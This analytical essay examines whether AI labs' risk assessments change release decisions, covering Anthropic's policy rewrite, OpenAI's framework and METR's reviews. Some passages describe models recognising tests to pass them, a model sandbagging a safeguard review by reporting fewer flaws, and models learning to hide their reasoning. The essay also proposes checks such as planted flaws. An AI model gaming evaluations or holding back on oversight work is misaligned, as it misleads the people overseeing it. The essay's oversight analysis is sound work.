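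Anthropic had reviewed the model before giving it to staff and restricted the release because of what it found, so none of this shows that it ignored an assessment. The delay affected the last step, checking the decision, because outsiders had no published analysis to examine while staff and partners were already using the model. According to the post, such details matter little in themselves for the risk of catastrophe, but a company that struggles with an easy checklist may also struggle with harder judgements under more pressure. That seems fair, although a badly drafted rule would be a less alarming explanation for the delay than carelessness.

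### Grok 4 arrived without a published assessment

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. Safety researchers at rival labs objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety completely irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results, so nobody outside could tell what the tests covered or whether a bad score would have made any difference.

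xAI published a model card, its name for a system card, on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. By then the card could not help anyone decide whether to start using the model. xAI was much quicker with its next releases. It published cards for Grok 4 Fast that September and Grok 4.1 that November at about the time each model came out, so on this point its practice did improve.

A published card is only weak evidence that the person in charge has read the assessment behind it. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk admitted at the 2026 trial that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his company, xAI, issues them. The unfamiliar name may have confused him, and he might get the same information in another form. xAI's framework does not identify who approves a release, but if Musk does, his answer makes it less likely that these documents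 affect his decisions.

### What resignations can show

Two resignations in autumn 2026 got far more attention than any model card. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

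Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not call the work fake, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that Anthropic would later skip steps in its oversight if the race continued, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

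City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct that staff believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger was agreeing about the danger, though many people took this as confirmation of the whole complaint. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

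David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson thought this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power.

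OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security. It had also just delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported alongside Robinson's criticism. One delay doesn't refute a complaint about three and a half years, but it is some evidence that safety concerns can hold up a launch there.

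Robinson's general claim deserves some weight because he watched many launches from the inside, and the GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases fit it. But in the published accounts of his essay, he does not name a launch that went ahead against the risk staff's advice or say who overruled them. Coxon worked on training and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have seen few release decisions there.

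Resignations are also weak evidence because people leave careful labs too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee resigns and publicly criticizes a careless lab in nine years out of ten, and a careful lab in six years out of ten, since both employ people who think AI might kill everyone. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular lab was careless should raise that estimate only to 60% after such a resignation. Only evidence that careful labs rarely produce would raise it much further.

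The absence of resignations means even less. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept some OpenAI shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it unlikely that he was after money, but it also shows what others would lose by following him. Staff may also fear being fired. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after reportedly finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave the company's confidential information to outsiders. Either way, colleagues with doubts about a launch may now be more careful about whom they tell.

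The emails OpenAI's executives received about monitoring are much less well known than either resignation, but they are better evidence. They record the employees' worries and the reason the executives gave for going ahead, and they were written before anyone knew about the breach. The public would learn a great deal if Robinson could release the equivalent messages for his 12 launches, including the ones in which his colleagues asked for more time and got it.

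## Do written thresholds bind when evidence is unclear or the cost is high?

In most of those cases, people had to argue for caution one launch at a time, often after executives had picked a date. Companies write thresholds into their safety frameworks to settle that argument in advance. They promise that if a model has a certain capability, they will have a specific protection in place or stop work on the model. For instance, if a model can help a beginner build a biological weapon, the company must have filters that block such help before it releases the model.

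### The case for deciding early

Executives who write a threshold in advance don't yet know which launch it will delay, and nobody has promised customers a date. They can consider how much protection a dangerous model needs without worrying about delaying a launch that month. Engineers also learn early what they will have to build. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against dangerous biology requests, which were ready when it launched Claude Opus 4.

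A public promise also gives a firm more to lose by going ahead. In the worked example, the firm that bore a tenth of the harm gained about 4.4 by releasing a flagged model. If it had promised to hold such models, and breaking the promise would lose it 6 in trust, it would hold the model. But if all the benefits and harms were ten times larger, it would gain about 44 by releasing the model, and would do so despite the same loss of trust. The firm could also change the promise instead of breaking it. If that lost it only 2 in trust, it would gain by rewriting the promise and releasing the model even in the original case.

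### Results that neither confirm nor exclude danger

An if-then rule also requires someone to determine whether its condition has been met, which Anthropic found much harder than it had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that they knew too little to be dangerous. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model could help a beginner complete months of laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

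Even a fairly large study can leave it unclear whether a model crosses a company's threshold. Suppose 150 beginners attempt a laboratory task, half of them with a model's help. Of the 75 with help, 18 succeed, compared with 12 of the 75 without it. The model seems to have made success 1.5 times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9. If the threshold is a doubling, the result is compatible both with a model that crosses it and with one that gives no help. To rule out a doubling at the same success rates, the company would need about 780 people.

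The company's next step depends on its default. If it goes ahead unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, it releases the model with ordinary safeguards, because nobody has shown a doubling. But nobody has ruled out a doubling either, so after the same trial, a company that waits until someone rules out the danger adds stronger safeguards or holds the model.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise tests. The test in the worked example flagged 80% of unsafe models, and passing it lowered the chance that a model was unsafe from 5% to 1.2%. If half of the unsafe models that it would have flagged recognise the test and behave well, it flags only 40%, and a model that passes has a 3.4% chance of being unsafe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company cannot guarantee that it will always be able to argue that its models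 won't commit sabotage, partly because models are getting better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Waiting is the safer default, but it becomes harder to sustain as models improve. Once every new model passes the easy tests, the company can no longer rule out the danger and must apply stronger safeguards every time. That is tolerable if the safeguards exist and cost little, as they did for Claude Opus 4 and to a lesser extent for Astra. If nobody knows how to build the next level of safeguards, the company would have to stop work on every new model under the same default, including harmless ones. People then have a strong reason to argue that the model is below the threshold, or to move the threshold.

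### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. This was the last version before Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

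Anthropic promised that if it had a model that needed stronger security and could not provide it immediately, it would not train another model of equal or greater ability. Staff would track the new model's abilities during the first stage of training and pause training if they matched the existing model's. For the existing model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those were impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It expected to need such steps rarely.

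Anthropic could also relax its requirements in two ways. First, a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. GovAI traces this clause to the first version of the policy, which allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in the second version, in October 2024. Second, Anthropic could change the policy with the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

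### What replaced the promise

Anthropic took the second way out. Version 3.0 came into force on 24 February 2026.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't exclude that a model has crossed a threshold | Treat it as having crossed | Report the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| The safeguards for a threshold aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or pause training and withdraw the model | No general duty to stop |
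| A model could greatly speed up AI research | Security against state-backed thieves, at a minimum | Such security is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| A rival is less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic kept its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it grades its own progress against.

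Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. At the time, that meant a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

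These clauses reverse the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic applied more protection when it was unsure of a model's abilities. Under version 3.0, it no longer has to keep its promise to delay if it is unsure about its competitors, and a company rarely has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell whether a clause applies.

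The new list of dangers was also soon out of date. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability to keep under review, but GovAI noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned it. Six weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the obligation in advance instead of relying on the footnote about reckless rivals, whose conditions nobody had yet met.

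Anthropic also argued that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible". The example doesn't quite fit, because according to GovAI, Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, from its promises to its recommendations. In May 2025 Anthropic had still described its required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning, though it had not yet worked out the higher ones in detail.

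Anthropic's other reason was political. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But ambiguous results make a weak case for action, and American political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it with an argument about incentives. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required enormously expensive security or a pause that might last years, so staff had a reason to conclude that no model had crossed it. If they can report a high risk without automatically stopping the company, they may report it more honestly. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in the company, but his argument is a good one.

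Karnofsky thinks a rule works best when its target is difficult but achievable. Anthropic's policy got many busy teams to cooperate on one such target, protection against misuse in biology. Protection against state-backed thieves was not achievable, at least within a couple of years. He expects that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors hire and raise money. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, and he wishes the original version had not given such a strong impression that it promised one.

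Anthropic's record gives some support to the argument about incentives. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming very difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold. However, crossing it would have required only security that Anthropic already had and a written case about the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic published a report of that kind on the model anyway.

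The timing of the rewrite suggests a less charitable explanation, because it took effect on the day Anthropic gave its staff wide access to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Karnofsky denied that high risk from current models had prompted the change, and said he had wanted it much sooner. Anthropic had clearly been working on a rewrite of that size for some time, but its leaders must also have had some idea of what their next model could do.

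### Did people rely on the promise?

Some critics accept much of this reasoning and still think Anthropic broke its word. One recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses had himself bound to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Critics also argue that people made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans that depended on a promise. Both sides may be right, since employees could easily have promised more in conversation than the company did in writing.

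Critics also argue that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. This is a little too strong, because a change has to go through the board and attracts criticism, as this one did. But they are right that the promise was supposed to restrain the same board and executives who could approve a rewrite.

GovAI's analysts began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, especially for models used only in-house. But they faulted Anthropic for letting people believe that the pause was binding. They also expected the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits a high risk would cause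 less outcry than a broken promise. They suggested promises that Anthropic could easily have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

The preference for honesty is reasonable, but a promise can be useful even if the company would break it under enough pressure. In the worked example, a penalty of 2 would stop a release worth 1 to the firm but not one worth 4.4. Anthropic gave up the part of the old promise that it probably would not have honoured, but also whatever restraint the promise provided in milder cases.

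### From version 3.1 to the November delay

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no clause requires it. According to Anthropic, that version took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. The sentence states only an intent to consider pausing, so nobody outside Anthropic could show that the company had broken it.

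Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In July Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically while other factors slowed it by as much, arguing that the trend might then continue instead of accelerating. That's a fair point, and Anthropic published each change with its reasons, unlike Silicon Valley Bank when it changed its model. But it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it redefines every few months as its models get closer to it.

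Anthropic has done better on the Roadmap's softer goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to match everything that outsiders found in the company's reward programmes. Karnofsky would presumably count this as a success for achievable targets, though Anthropic both chose the target and judged the result.

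On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had put back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, not a delay in training.

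Amodei called the decision proactive, and nothing in the published account suggests that a threshold required it. Anthropic therefore slowed down voluntarily nine months after dropping its promise to pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can slow down without a rule. The same executives can therefore also end the delay without meeting any written standard. The decision was a weak test of whether Anthropic would slow down when doing so would hurt it badly. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reported, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do serious harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

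### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI loosened parts of its own framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Until then it had tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, alongside dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. In the new Preparedness Framework, it kept only dangers that met several criteria, including that the harm be severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. It moved persuasion to its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them, such as limits on political campaigning.

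The criteria are sensible, and the harm from persuasive AI may well build up too slowly for pre-launch tests to catch. But GPT-4o's medium rating came from persuasion, and under the earlier framework, a high rating that remained after safeguards would have barred a release. Under the revised framework, no persuasion score can block a release.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another lab releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's old footnote did not require safeguards stronger than a rival's. But OpenAI's minimum still depends on the rival's safeguards, so the least careful lab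 determines how far OpenAI may lower its own.

The argument behind these clauses is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival already offers one, stronger filters elsewhere add little protection. But the risk of accidents adds up across labs. If two labs each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and one lab's carelessness doesn't make the other's accident any less harmful. A clause about rivals should therefore apply only to misuse. Neither company limited its clause in this way, although OpenAI's condition about the overall risk could have the same effect if OpenAI applies it strictly.

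### When a model helps to assess models

Any threshold depends on the quality of the work behind the test results, and labs now give some of that work to AI. Anthropic, for example, has automated the search for ways past its filters. Anthropic warned in February that by the time AI can automate research, it may do much of the work behind risk assessments and may also be good at deceiving people and hiding evidence.

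A lab that relies on such a model could get a falsely reassuring assessment. Suppose staff ask the model to look for flaws in a new model's safeguards, and it reports that it has finished after finding ten, when it would have found 16 if it had worked normally. The safeguards then look better than they are. A company that goes ahead unless someone shows danger will have less evidence of danger, and one that waits until someone rules out danger is only slightly better off, because it will accept the incomplete search as thorough unless its staff know that the model held back.

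Anthropic recommends that labs at that stage hold their risk analyses to very high standards of evidence and consider whether the models have manipulated that evidence. One easy check is to plant known flaws in the material the model reviews. If staff plant 20 flaws and the model reports 12, it is probably also missing about 40% of the real flaws of that kind, provided it can't tell which ones staff planted. Staff could also give part of the job to another company's model and compare the two models' findings.

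## How could an outsider tell whether an assessment had any effect?

People outside a lab usually see a favourable assessment followed by a launch. They would see the same thing whether a bad result would have stopped the launch or the chief executive never read the assessment. A lab's staff can test a model by planting flaws for it to find and counting how many it misses, but outsiders have no such test for the lab's decisions.

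Most of the evidence that would distinguish these cases is inside the company. Outside reviewers have begun to get access to some of it, especially at Anthropic, but so far they have mainly checked whether the assessments are right, not whether any decisions changed because of them.

### What a record with no changes shows

Suppose that an effective risk function changes 15% of the decisions it assesses and an ineffective one changes none. If the decisions are independent, an effective function would change none of 20 decisions only about 4% of the time (0.85^20), and none of five about 44% of the time. Someone who initially thought the function equally likely to be effective or ineffective should put the chance that it is effective at about 4% after 20 unchanged decisions, but about 31% after five.

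A run of unchanged decisions is therefore informative only if it is long, and labs launch major models too rarely to build up a long run quickly. David Robinson worked on 12 launches in three and a half years at OpenAI. If an effective assessment function has a 15% chance of changing any one launch, it would still change none of 12 about 14% of the time. The 15% is also a guess, and a lab whose models really were safe would seldom need to change its plans.

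Good risk staff do much of their work before the final review, as when Anthropic decided early to protect Claude Opus 4, so the review may change nothing. Companies also choose which changes to announce. The table assumes that a third of all changes happen at the final review and that the company announces half of its changes.

| What outsiders can see | Visible changes per decision | Chance of seeing none in 5 | Chance of seeing none in 20 |
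|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 15% | 44% | 4% |
| Only changes the company announces | 7.5% | 68% | 21% |
| Only changes at the final review | 5% | 77% | 36% |
| Only announced changes at the final review | 2.5% | 88% | 60% |

Under the last set of assumptions, even an effective team would usually go 20 launches without a visible change.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Counting changes is a poor test, so an outsider needs evidence about individual decisions. The table lists kinds of evidence roughly in order from easiest to hardest to fake.

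| Evidence | What it could prove | Access it needs | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | What the company promised | None | The company may ignore the promise or rewrite it |
| System card | Which tests and results the company reported | None | Staff may write it after the decision and leave things out |
| Dated drafts and decision logs | That a plan changed after an assessment | Internal files with their edit history | Managers may stage a change or discuss the real plan elsewhere |
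| Written reasons for overrides | That the decision-maker knew the advice and rejected it | Internal files | Risk staff may recommend only what they expect executives to accept |
| Dissenting opinions | That somebody objected before the outcome was known | Internal files, including messages | Staff may be afraid to object, or may object to everything |
| Confidential staff interviews | Whether the files match what people saw | Private contact with staff whom the auditor chooses | Volunteers may be untypical, and memories change |
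| Computing records | Whether a training run really stopped, and when | Detailed logs, schedules and bills | The lab may move the work elsewhere, and a stop does not reveal its cause |

Companies write frameworks and system cards for the public, so these are most useful for comparing later behaviour with earlier promises. Embarrassing admissions deserve more trust, because a company has little reason to invent them. In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and conceded that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. But Anthropic went on using the model, so the admission is evidence that staff looked for faults, but not that the faults could have stopped anything.

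Dated drafts are the most direct evidence of influence because they can show the plan before and after an assessment. A version history that software saves automatically is more trustworthy than a memo with a date typed at the top. Managers who know an auditor will compare drafts could still cheat by first proposing a reckless plan and then appearing to give way.

A record of an override or a dissent is harder to fake afterwards because several people usually have copies, as with the emails that OpenAI employees sent before the Hugging Face breach. If there are no dissents on file, everyone may have agreed, or people may have learned that objecting was bad for their careers.

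Large training runs leave traces in job schedules, electricity use and bills, which different people keep. An auditor could use these records to find out when OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 began and ended, and so whether it was over before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. The records could not show why OpenAI paused. They would have to be detailed, because a lab that stops one run and gives the chips to other work uses as much electricity as before. A run that the lab held before it started leaves no trace, so the auditor would need the schedule showing when it was due to begin.

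Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. That would make this kind of check much easier, as long as the auditor could see the raw logs and not just the company's summary.

### How an auditor could test a sample of decisions

With enough access, an auditor could estimate how often assessments change a lab's decisions, much as a financial auditor checks a sample of payments:

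1. List every decision in the period to train a model further, use it in-house or release it. Build the list from launch calendars, computing schedules and staff access permissions as well as the risk team's files, because a decision that skipped the review won't be in those files.
2. Examine all the biggest decisions and a random sample of the rest. The company should not choose the sample.
3. Reconstruct the plan as it stood before the assessment, including the date, the users, the safeguards and the computing budget.
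4. Compare that plan with what happened, and look for the reason behind each difference.
5. Ask the decision-maker and the risk staff, separately, what result would have stopped the launch. Check their answers against anything they wrote before the tests.

The sample of decisions has to be fairly large. Suppose a lab made 40 decisions in a year and its assessments changed six of them. A random sample of 10 would miss all six about 15% of the time, while a sample of 20 would miss all six only about 1% of the time.

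Asking what result would have stopped a launch matters most when nothing changed after the assessment. If nobody can name such a result, the assessment probably could not have changed the launch. An auditor who asked this question a week before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users might have exposed the lack of a test for sycophancy.

After a successful launch, executives can probably name a result that they say would have stopped them, even if it wouldn't have. An auditor inside the company could avoid this by writing down the plan and the stopping conditions before the tests finish. A lab could also hold drills in which the risk staff submit an invented bad result and the auditor checks whether the launch stops. The executives would have to agree to the drills in advance, as companies already do with fake phishing emails, and somebody would have to end each drill before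 it cost much.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

No reviewer has yet published an audit of this kind. The closest published work is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first of these reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR's reviewers read the full report and a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism of it, and asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability.

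METR agreed that the risk was low, but one of its follow-up questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. Anthropic investigated properly only after METR asked for details. Using evidence it had all along, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

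METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, led to more revisions. METR asked for information on more than two dozen points in February 2026. After Anthropic changed its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Later auditors can easily check whether the company followed a numerical recommendation like this.

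The most critical review concerned whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company got that result. The lowest possible answer to the most important question was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance within three months, so the answer of an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring. Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then counted all five as believing that the model did not meet the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

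METR saw only summaries of those conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. The raw answers were much more informative than the published sentence about them, which is a good reason to let auditors see original records.

METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated to reflect the corrections it expected from Anthropic, and advised readers to use the original. Outsiders can compare the two to see which criticisms the company answered by changing its report. Few labs give outsiders a similar view of their own drafts.

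### Did the reviews change any decisions?

The reviews changed Anthropic's documents, but there is no public sign that they changed a release or a training run. Most came too late to do so. METR began its first review on 20 August 2025, three months after Anthropic had launched Opus 4. It finished reviewing the research-automation argument for Opus 4.6 on 27 April 2026. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for two months.

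METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic could not have used those months of public experience to justify the launch, because they came afterward. The company may have had other good evidence at the time, but the argument it published was not enough to persuade a well-informed and fairly sympathetic outsider.

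A review before release has a better chance of affecting the decision. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model came out, using scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one member of Anthropic's staff and ten working days with the model. But the published summary doesn't cover what Anthropic would have done if METR had found something alarming, so whether this assessment could have stopped the launch is as hard to tell as whether Anthropic's own could have.

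METR's latest disagreement with Anthropic is about whether the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, which is late for an early warning. An outsider trying to tell whether the assessment affected decisions would want to know what Anthropic would have done differently in July if it had agreed with METR.

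### What the reviewers could not see or publish

In its first review, METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. Such interviews are a good way to catch a company that misrepresents itself, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown.

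Access has varied a lot since then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had far more access for the work it published in November, but could share less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

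That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is worthwhile if METR is more independent than Anthropic, which depends on the terms under which METR works.

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
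|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal criticism, one interview | Could check for confidential material; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal criticism, written answers | Could veto or redact; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, but only summaries of the follow-ups | Could veto or redact; did neither |
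| September 2026 | Research ability of Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten working days, company data | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Extensive non-public data | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence from the accompanying assessment |

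A company's veto over publishing a review is less dangerous if people know that the review is under way. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 reports, so outsiders would have noticed if either of its two reviews had never appeared. METR wanted Anthropic to control only redactions, and METR's November statement mentions no other power for Anthropic.

### Who chose and paid the reviewers

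Anthropic chose METR. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did not charge for its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. It asks donors to support its work, and METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR also lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it free access to models and tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

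These arrangements are better than a fee that a company could withdraw after a bad review, but METR still needs the labs' cooperation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could take away any authority METR has there. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to step aside.

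The criticism about authority is clearly right, since METR cannot stop a launch and Anthropic could end its access. The criticism about closeness is harder to judge. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate even though Anthropic had a veto over the review, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do that. But all these reviews ended in agreement that the risk was low, so nobody has seen what would happen if METR concluded that it was high.

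Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now have equipment and desks at the company, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Evaluators working on site could record plans before an assessment and see what happens to those plans afterwards. They may also grow friendlier with the staff they are watching, as embedded risk staff do.

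METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noted that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

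Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Joint studies like this make it harder for one lab to pick a lenient reviewer, and outsiders would notice if a lab refused to take part.

### How much assurance should an audit give?

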